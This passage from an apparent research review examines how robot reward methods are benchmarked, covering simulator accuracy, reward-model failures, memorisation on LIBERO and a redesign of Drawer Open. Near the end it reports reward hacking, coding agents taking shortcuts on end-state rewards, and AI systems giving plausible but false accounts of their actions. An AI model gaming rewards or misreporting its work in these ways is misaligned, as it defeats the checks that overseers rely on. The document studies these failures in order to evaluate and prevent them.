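| Simulator | Average correlation with real scores | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
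| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The lowest and highest figures are for different kinds of change. VLA-Arena, for instance, predicted the effect of rewording instructions almost perfectly but the effect of changes in appearance poorly. SIMPLER didn't test unfamiliar objects, so its average leaves them out. REALM was also the only simulator that got the order of difficulty right, with unfamiliar objects hurting the policies most and changes in appearance least. After the researchers briefly trained the policies on REALM's own scenes, its average correlation rose to 0.88.

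A correlation across five policies can change a lot if one of them does unusually well or badly. The physical scores are also noisy, because the researchers ran only five real rollouts for each policy, task and kind of change. The results are good evidence that simulators differ in how well they predict real scores, but the exact figures are less reliable.

A low correlation can have causes other than inaccurate physics. The Toyota team's policies turned a mug the right way up more often in the real world than in simulation, apparently because the simulator stopped attempts at a time limit even if the robot was about to succeed. When the team applied the same limit to the real-world attempts, the success rate was similarly low.

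### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

An imperfect simulator can still save some physical tests if researchers measure how wrong it is. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim:

1. Choose a large number of scenes and run the policy in a simulated version of each.
2. Pick some of the scenes at random and run the policy there on the physical robot too.
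3. In those paired scenes, subtract the simulated score from the real one, and average the differences.
4. Add this correction to the average simulated score over all the scenes.

In symbols, the estimate is

real score ≈ mean(simulated score, all scenes) + mean(real − simulated, paired scenes)

Suppose the average simulated score is 70% over 760 scenes. In the 60 scenes tested both ways, the average is 68% in simulation and 58% on the physical robot. The correction is −10 points, so the estimate for the real robot is 60%. The method also calculates a confidence interval, which allows for the chance that the 60 scenes were unusual.

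If the simulator overestimates real scores by about the same amount in every scene, 60 pairs are enough to measure the error precisely. If it greatly overestimates them in one scene and greatly underestimates them in the next, the differences between simulated and real scores can vary more than the real scores do, in which case the simulated runs add nothing useful.

Badithela and colleagues first tried this with a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate. They tested it on other objects. Each real score averaged five attempts, so the 60 paired objects took 300 physical rollouts. The correlation between the paired real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width of the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reduced the number of physical tests needed for the same precision by over 25%.

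With another policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest of that policy's four starting positions, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared, even though the robot, policy and simulator were the same. A simulator that predicts real scores well over a wide range of scenes may therefore be useless for distinguishing between a few similar ones.

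More simulation could not make up for this. Even in the case with moderate correlation, the interval stopped narrowing after about 5,000 extra simulated runs, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 physical runs. The correction also applies only to the score the researchers chose, so if that score leaves out how the robot handles an object, the corrected estimate does too.

### The reward has to transfer as well

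All these comparisons are about policies, but the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how something performs in simulation and on a physical robot, can affect either a policy or a reward. A policy might learn to open a simulated drawer and then get stuck on a real one with a stiff runner. The reward could still be right, since it would give no credit for a shut drawer. In another laboratory, the robot might move well, but the reward model might misclassify a shadow as a gap and score the shut drawer as open.

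A reward doesn't always have to work outside simulation. If researchers train a policy entirely in simulation and then move it to a physical arm, the reward never receives a real image. *ROSETTA* and Luo and colleagues both moved policies this way. But if a robot keeps learning in someone's kitchen, its reward has to work with real cameras and recognise the failures that happen there.

In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) tested rewards under these conditions to see whether examples of failure that are easy to collect could improve a reward model as much as ones that are harder to collect. They gathered examples from four sources for five tasks: putting a spoon on a plate, putting tape in a box, taking the lid off a pot, pouring from a cup and stacking cups.

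| Source of failures | Physical robot needed? | Who scored the examples | Collected per task | Used for robot training, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding the arm by hand, then replaying the movement | Yes | A person | 5 | 5 |
| Running an existing policy | Yes | A person | 20 | 10 |
| Filming a person's hand | No | A person | 20 | 10 |
| Simulating a copy of the scene | For one demonstration | A program | 30 | 10 |

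Each set made on purpose also includes one success. To make the simulated failures, the researchers replayed a successful demonstration and spoiled it at some stage, for example by having the gripper let go too early. A program scored each attempt by counting the task steps the robot completed.

They adapted Robometer separately with each kind of example. They then used the adapted rewards to train a physical arm on three of the tasks and tested each policy 20 times. Policies trained with the unadapted Robometer succeeded 40% of the time on average, compared with 60% to 73.3% for the adapted versions. Examples collected by guiding the arm by hand, the most expensive source, gave the highest average.

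Much of the improvement came from the cup-stacking task. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and the unadapted Robometer scored the scene at about 0.5 before the robot had moved any. Training on this reward cut the success rate from 45% to 5%. The arm was physically able to do the task, so the failure clearly came from the reward rather than the policy. On the lid-removal task, by contrast, training on the unadapted reward reached 80% success, within the 70% to 100% range of the adapted rewards.

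Thiruvenkadam and colleagues conclude that the cheaper sources are competitive. They may be right, but their experiment was too small to rank the sources. Each average comes from 60 rollouts, and reliably telling 60% from 73.3% would take about 195 per source. The researchers also seem to have done only one training run for each combination of reward and task.

After every attempt, a person recorded whether it had succeeded, and the researchers combined this label with Robometer's score to produce the training reward. The experiment therefore shows that a better reward model can speed up or improve learning when a person is already checking the result, but not that the model could replace that person's checks.

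The researchers also compared the reward models on 250 recorded attempts by two other policies. The rewards often got worse with more examples, though the cause may have been the longer training that came with larger sets. The adapted reward did worse than the original Robometer with 20 examples per task from the existing policy, or with 25 to 30 from simulation. Untextured simulations were as useful as realistic ones with five examples per task, but with ten only the realistic ones helped.

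Scores on these recordings only loosely predicted success on the robot. Across the 15 combinations of reward and task, the correlation with robot success was 0.40 for scores on ranking attempts and 0.24 for scores on detecting success, and either could be due to chance. The broken reward for stacking cups did show up in the recordings, which fits the earlier evidence from RoboReward.

These results support using simulated failures to teach a reward model about real ones, but they don't show that researchers could also have tested the finished reward in simulation. The scripted failures included weak grips, collisions and early releases, but none in which the robot correctly handled the wrong object, the mistake Luo and colleagues found in Robometer.

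### Why some roboticists came round to simulation

Some roboticists who once avoided simulation on principle now rely on it. They had good reasons for avoiding it. A researcher who wants a robot to handle a soft toy or a Rubik's cube can buy one and put it on the table, whereas simulating it convincingly might take weeks. Real rooms also have clutter and bad lighting without anyone having to design them.

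Testing becomes difficult once a robot can do hundreds of tasks, because researchers have to test it on hundreds of tasks, in different rooms and with different objects. Measuring one success rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 attempts, or 125 hours at three minutes each. If every new idea needs that much testing, researchers can try only a few, and they have to concentrate on ideas that might bring large improvements because they can't detect small ones. Improvements of a percentage point or less have added up to a lot in fields such as image recognition, where testing takes minutes.

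Simulated tests can run in parallel and overnight. A change to the robot's software might make old physical recordings useless, but researchers can generate simulated data again. A sensible compromise is to combine several inexpensive measures, such as success in simulation and scores on recorded attempts, and keep checking them against a smaller number of physical tests.

This is a strong argument for using simulation in everyday research, but faster testing helps only if methods that score better in simulation also perform better on real robots. Otherwise, a team could spend a year improving its simulated score with no gain in real performance.

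Defenders of physical testing can point out that simulators handle friction, delayed sensor readings, cloth and liquids badly, as Zhou and colleagues mention. Arkhangelskiy argues that simulated benchmarks miss real-world perception, delays and safety, and that they complement physical tests rather than replace them. Physical testing is also useful for reward methods because real robots fail in ways nobody planned, and a simulator can't produce those failures unless its designers allowed for them.

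Physical tests have limits too. RoboArena lets evaluators choose almost any task, which makes it hard to change one thing at a time, such as the camera angle. A physical test with 20 rollouts may also give the wrong answer by chance, even if it is perfectly realistic. People can judge videos of simulated robots, so human judgement isn't unique to physical tests.

### Does the cost justify the evidence?

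High costs are a good reason to use simulation, but they don't make its results more accurate. If a physical test is unaffordable, the reward's performance on a real robot may remain unknown.

Lower costs per attempt can improve the evidence by allowing larger experiments, such as Luo and colleagues' repeated training runs. Researchers often have to choose between a precise answer about a simulated robot and an imprecise one about a real robot, and which is better depends on the claim they are testing.

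A simulated experiment can provide direct evidence that training on a certain reward can make a robot open the wrong drawer. The fault comes from how the reward scores outcomes, so finding it doesn't require perfect physics. In this case, the fault also persisted on a physical arm.

Even a million simulated attempts would not establish that a reward model will recognise failures in a real kitchen unless someone had also checked the model's scores on real attempts. These checks don't require training a new policy every time. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' 250 recorded attempts would have taken about 12 hours to collect at three minutes each, and they were enough to show that Robometer gave credit for cups the robot hadn't touched.

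## What must a benchmark contain before success on it supports the claim?

Suppose a preference-learning method succeeds on Drawer Open 79% of the time. Researchers could cite this result as evidence for at least three claims, each of which requires more from the benchmark than the one before.

| Claim | What a benchmark must show | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| The method works on these simulated tasks | Policies do well over several training runs, and do worse when another reward replaces the learned one | Success on other versions of the same tasks |
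| The method captures what people want from physical robots | Independent people judge that the robot did what they asked, in scenes where it could easily have done something else, with some of the tests on real robots | Success with other people, homes and objects |
| The method would help specify goals for much more capable AI | The method keeps working as the systems trained with it become more capable | That this continues in systems nobody has built, doing things people can't easily judge |

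Most published results on Meta-World support the first claim reasonably well, but using them to support the second or third is problematic.

### Measuring what you mean to measure

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the thing it is supposed to measure. Psychologists use the term because they often test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks for language models. It found that only 53% came with any argument for their construct validity, and only 16% with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

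Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the reference answers. They judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

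The same division applies to Drawer Open. When researchers use it to test a reward method, the phenomenon is how well the method captures what someone wants. The task is to open one simulated drawer after learning from a simulated teacher's choices, and the metric is the share of attempts that bring the handle within 3 centimetres of the target. The metric suits the task well, but neither is closely related to the phenomenon.

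One standard question is whether the task has content validity, meaning that it covers all the important parts of the phenomenon. Someone who asks a robot to open a drawer may care about which drawer it opens, how fast, how noisily, and what happens to the things inside, but the metric covers none of these.

A benchmark's score should also depend only on what the benchmark is meant to measure. In these tasks, the success rate depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward-specification method. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such other factors separately, as researchers do when they train a second policy on the true reward or run the reward-replacement test.

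It also matters whether the score predicts anything outside the test. To find out, researchers could rank several reward methods on Drawer Open, have human judges rank them again on physical drawers, and compare the two rankings.

Adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't help much. Bean and colleagues describe a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on that exam won't predict how it copes with larger numbers. Meta-World has a similar bias towards goals that are easy to write, so a method could do well on all 50 tasks without facing one that is hard to write. Repeating the experiment doesn't help either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it should cover.

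### Teachers that make mistakes

The usual simulated teacher always picks the clip with the higher hidden reward. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues made the teacher more like a person by adding one weakness at a time:

- **Noise:** the teacher usually picks the better clip, but is less reliable when the two are close.
- **Mistakes:** the teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- **Skipping:** the teacher refuses to answer if neither clip is good enough.
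- **Ties:** the teacher calls two clips equal if their rewards are close.
- **Short memory:** the end of a clip counts for more than the beginning.

The noise and the short memory both come from an extended version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

R(A) = γᴴ⁻¹r₁ + γᴴ⁻²r₂ + … + r_H

H is the number of steps in the clip. If β is 0, the teacher picks at random, and if β is very large, the teacher always picks the clip with the higher total. The short-memory teacher uses γ = 0.9, so a step 20 steps before the end counts only 12% as much as the last one. A robot that knocks something over and then finishes neatly might still do well with this teacher.

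Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 preference method on two walking tasks and two Meta-World tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly with the noisy teacher and the one that made mistakes. Label smoothing, a common remedy that trains a model to be less certain of every label, didn't help. Skips and ties were less of a problem. On a four-legged robot, teachers that used them led to better results than one that always picked a winner.

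This is good evidence that a perfect teacher makes preference methods look more robust than they are. But the preferences of all B-Pref's teachers are still derived from the hidden reward. A teacher who is wrong about 10% of drawer clips makes the goal harder to learn, but the goal is still to get the handle to the target. The *ROSETTA* annotator who preferred a gentle push that missed the target wasn't making a mistake of this kind, and no amount of random error in a simulated teacher would produce such a preference. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that a single weakness may not describe a real person, who might get tired, forget the start of the clip and misclick in the same session.

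### When the answer is already in the training data

A language model that writes a good reward for Meta-World's Drawer Open task may have seen one in training, because Meta-World's reward code is public. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists benchmark repositories among the usual sources of contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Blog posts and written solutions can also contaminate training data, even if they don't match the test material word for word. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) reports that language models tend to do better on test items that resemble their training data.

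This hardly matters to someone who just wants a simulated arm to open a drawer, but it matters for the second claim, because a model can't look up in a public repository what a particular person wants from a robot. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, which is some evidence that GPT-4 didn't simply copy them. It could still have reused their general structure, such as a bonus for bringing the gripper close to the handle.

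The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers alter a benchmark's questions to find out which models had learned the original ones. For Drawer Open, they could rename the simulator's variables, which would make the published code harder to reproduce from memory, or ask for the drawer to stop halfway, so that a remembered reward would be wrong. The textbook also describes it as a warning sign when a model's benchmark score rises after training on random rewards.

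Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test items private. This works only for a while. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes of one set of mathematics problems that even unpublished problems may get into training data over time. Contamination can also happen more slowly, without involving training data. When many researchers use the same benchmark, they keep the methods that do well on it and drop the rest, so the surviving methods gradually become specialised to it. This could have happened with Meta-World, which researchers have used since 2019.

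### Policies that have memorised the test

A policy can also do well by repeating what it has seen. The clearest evidence comes from LIBERO, a suite of 130 simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations. Researchers use LIBERO mainly to test vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn images and an instruction into robot movements. Several of these models now succeed on it more than 95% of the time.

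Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, note that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. When they moved objects further or changed the task, some success rates fell from over 90% to zero. In one scene, they replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup and told the robot to pick up the dressing, and it picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing and left nothing in its place, the robot grasped at the air. It also reached for the dressing when the instruction was "xxx".

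Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of change. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, dropped from 97% success to 60% when they moved the camera and to 37% when they changed the arm's starting pose. They also concluded that such models tend to ignore instructions. Rewording the instructions only lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 82%. On one group of tasks, it did almost as well with no instruction at all, and its success rate was close to zero when they asked for a different object in the same scene.

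That conclusion was probably too strong. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, repeated the LIBERO-PRO tests on two newer models after correcting how the instructions reached the models. They labelled 381 attempts by one of the models, π0.5, at altered tasks. In 69% of the attempts, the robot repeated a movement it had learned for the original task or another task, or mixed such movements. It followed the new requirement, at least roughly, in 27%, and moved incoherently in 4%. Changing the instruction often made the robot switch to another familiar task. It was therefore using the words, but mainly to choose which memorised movement to perform.

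Chen and colleagues also separate two kinds of change that an average score combines. A new camera angle or a reworded instruction leaves the correct movement much the same, whereas swapping two objects or naming a different target requires a different movement. Both models did much worse on the second kind.

This distinction helps to explain a result from November 2026. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built a program that looks up what to do in the demonstrations:

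1. Store every second frame of 1,693 demonstrations, along with the movements that followed it.
2. While the robot is running, find the 13 stored moments most similar to the current one, with no more than one from each demonstration.
3. Blend the movements that followed those moments, giving more weight to the closest matches.

Nobody trains a policy at any point. The table compares the program with some of the nine VLA models they tested.

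| Policy | Success on LIBERO | Success on 420 altered LIBERO-Plus tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5% | 82.6% |
| X-VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% |
| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% |
| Looking up demonstrations | 91.7% | 82.4% |

The lookup program beat seven of the nine models on the altered tasks and lost less of its original score than any of them. A policy can therefore do well on LIBERO, and even on a benchmark designed to be harder to memorise, by repeating demonstrations. This doesn't prove that the models repeat demonstrations, though Grachev and colleagues also found that the models' movements stayed close to the demonstrated ones. Most of LIBERO-Plus's changes leave the correct movement roughly the same, so they are a better test of whether a policy can cope with a new camera angle than of whether it understands a request.

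If a policy already succeeds 90% of the time by repeating demonstrations, a reward can improve it only a little, so a high final score is weak evidence that the reward was good. A benchmark for reward methods therefore needs instructions and scenes in which repeating the demonstrated movement fails.

### Who can judge what

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and groups them by who or what supplies the judgement.

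| Judge | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People | Almost any task, including how the robot did it | Slow and expensive, and sometimes inconsistent |
| Written rules | Anything a program can calculate, such as positions, speeds and the order of events | They miss whatever the author left out, and often need exact positions that only a simulator has |
| Learned models | Many tasks, from video, at any moment | They can be wrong about unfamiliar behaviour |
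| Signals from the robot's own model | Whether a situation looks familiar or predictable | A familiar-looking failure can pass |

The survey finds that judges that are cheaper and easier to consult are generally less trustworthy. People are still the most direct source of evidence about what people want, but researchers seldom report how often human judges are wrong.

Built-in success checks belong to the second group, but a written rule can also cover a whole attempt instead of just the end state. Wan and colleagues describe rules that produce a margin, which is positive if the robot obeyed the rule and negative if it didn't. For a drawer that should never move faster than 0.2 metres per second, the margin would be

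margin = 0.2 − highest speed of the drawer

If a rule limits the drawer's opening speed to 0.2 metres per second, an arm that opens it at 0.1 has a margin of 0.1, and one that opens it at 0.5 has a margin of −0.3. Such a rule is easy to add in simulation if someone thinks of it, and it adds information that a success rate doesn't contain. In the benchmarks Wan and colleagues reviewed that scored safety separately, the policies that completed more tasks were not safer.

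Learned judges need an extra check if they also supply the reward, since training against a reward can exploit its mistakes. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the first and last versions of the policy twice, once with the judge used in training and once with a panel of other judges, and then calculating

share of improvement confirmed = improvement according to the panel / improvement according to the training judge

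If the training judge's average score rises by 0.40 and the panel's by 0.10, the panel's scores support a quarter of the improvement. That fraction is weak evidence if all the judges miss the same errors, so the panel should probably include some people.

### Would it help with more capable AI?

Rocamonde and colleagues, who used CLIP to teach a simulated humanoid to kneel, call their method a toy model of schemes in which pretrained models oversee other AI systems. (A pretrained model has learned from a large collection of text or images before being given a particular job.) They have in mind schemes like Constitutional AI, in which one language model supervises another using a short set of written principles. They don't suggest relying on their method alone to control powerful AI.

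They argue that the two settings have the same structure. Someone describes a goal in words, a pretrained model evaluates whether the behaviour fits the description, and another system learns from the evaluation. Most research on such schemes uses only text, so experiments with robots might reveal problems that text doesn't. Researchers could then study the badly trained robots and test remedies. In early experiments with smaller CLIP models, Rocamonde and colleagues noticed what looked like reward hacking, and it went away when they used larger ones. That is encouraging, but making the system being trained more capable would also make it better at finding the evaluating model's mistakes, and enlarging only the evaluating model doesn't test that.

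One objection is that the humanoid learned entirely by reinforcement learning. In the Alignment Forum discussion of value-learning benchmarks, one participant expected the first powerful AI systems to involve a lot of pretraining, and so had little interest in agents trained by reinforcement learning alone. Conveying a goal to a language model may be a different problem, because its pretraining text contains a great deal of information about what people want, whereas the humanoid starts with random movements and no such information.

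The participant who proposed the video-game benchmark replied that moving from games to text means giving up the exact score. Without that score, an AI system answering in text could make up a plausible account of what its actions would achieve. The participant also doubted that pretraining solves the problem. A model may contain a lot of information about human values, but someone still has to extract it in a form that another system can pursue very hard without going wrong.

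The objection is weaker against recent robot experiments. Even in the humanoid study, the judge was pretrained, and many robot policies now are too. But large differences remain. A policy that only moves a gripper can't argue for a higher score, so drawer experiments leave out some of the ways a more capable system could mislead people.

A different objection is that behaviour learned in a test may not carry over to deployment. An AI system might learn to be compassionate in a simulation full of other AI systems but be indifferent to humans. Critics who argue this also doubt that searching for good rewards in simulation would help at present. If a reward has 100 adjustable settings and every combination leads to dangerous behaviour, even an excellent search will return a dangerous reward. They want theoretical work first, to find a family of rewards that contains some good ones, though they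 accept that choosing the exact settings would then take experiments.

Tests with simulated drawers can't resolve this objection, but they can reveal faults that also occur in more capable systems. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes how developers train language-model agents with rewards based on, for instance, tests of the agent's final code or a comparison of a database with the desired result. Like a check on a drawer handle, these rewards depend on the end state, and they work only if the agent can't reach that state without doing the task properly. Benchmarks of reward hacking show that leading agents take shortcuts when they can. The proposed remedy is to check every requirement, including how the agent did the work, against records that the agent can't alter.

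The humanoid that threw its package and the coding agent that takes a shortcut share a problem that is easier to see in the robot. This makes failures in simulation more informative than successes. If a reward method already goes wrong with three drawers, there is reason to worry about it elsewhere, whereas a method that works may do so only because there were few ways to cheat and the designers had thought of them all. A benchmark aimed at the third claim would at least have to vary the capability of the policy and of the judge separately, and measure whether the gap between judged and real success grows. Even if the gap didn't grow, extending that result to far more capable systems would still be a guess.

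### Rebuilding the drawer benchmark

The second claim is within reach of an ordinary laboratory. Suppose researchers want to compare four reward methods on an improved version of Drawer Open, with six instructions and three training runs for each combination. They also include two controls, a constant reward and a reward written by an engineer, which brings the total to 108 trained policies. They would need to make these changes, with costs that are rough estimates:

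1. **Add ways to go wrong.** Replace the single drawer with a chest of three, leave one partly open, and stand a glass on top. An engineer might need a week to build and test this. The task also becomes harder to control, so the policies should start from demonstrations.
2. **Let people write the instructions.** Ask 30 people how they would want a robot to open a drawer in their home, and choose six answers that differ in more than the drawer's final position. At ten minutes each, this takes five hours.
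3. **Make the familiar movement wrong.** Use the same instruction in scenes that call for different movements, for example by moving the socks to another drawer. The robot must be able to see the difference. When Chen and colleagues trained a policy on mirrored scenes that looked too much like the originals, its success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The main cost is in designing and checking the extra scenes.
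4. **Keep the test scenes and some instructions private.** This makes memorising harder, but the organisers have to run every entry themselves and write new material from time to time.
5. **Use human teachers.** Give each training run 700 comparisons, or the same amount of time for another kind of feedback. People have to watch long enough to notice how the drawer moves, so ten seconds per comparison is more realistic than three. The 72 runs that need feedback would take 140 hours.
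6. **Use separate human judges.** Show ten videos of each policy to the person who wrote the instruction and to an outsider, without telling either which reward was used. At a minute per video, this takes 36 hours. Rules for speed, force and movement of the other drawers can run alongside at almost no cost.
7. **Test some policies on a real chest of drawers.** Running one policy for each reward and instruction 20 times means 720 attempts, or 36 hours at three minutes each. With 120 attempts per reward, the researchers could reliably tell a 60% success rate from one of about 77%, but not from 70%. They should also run any learned reward on videos of these attempts to find out whether it recognises real failures.

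Together, these changes take about 217 hours of people's time, not counting engineering and computing, while the usual version of Drawer Open takes almost none. Most of the extra time goes on human teaching, so a laboratory with less money could use three instructions instead of six and save nearly half of the total. It could also use a simulated teacher while developing a method and bring in people only for the final comparison. Dropping the human judges would save only 36 hours, and the study would no longer measure whether the robot had done what anyone asked.
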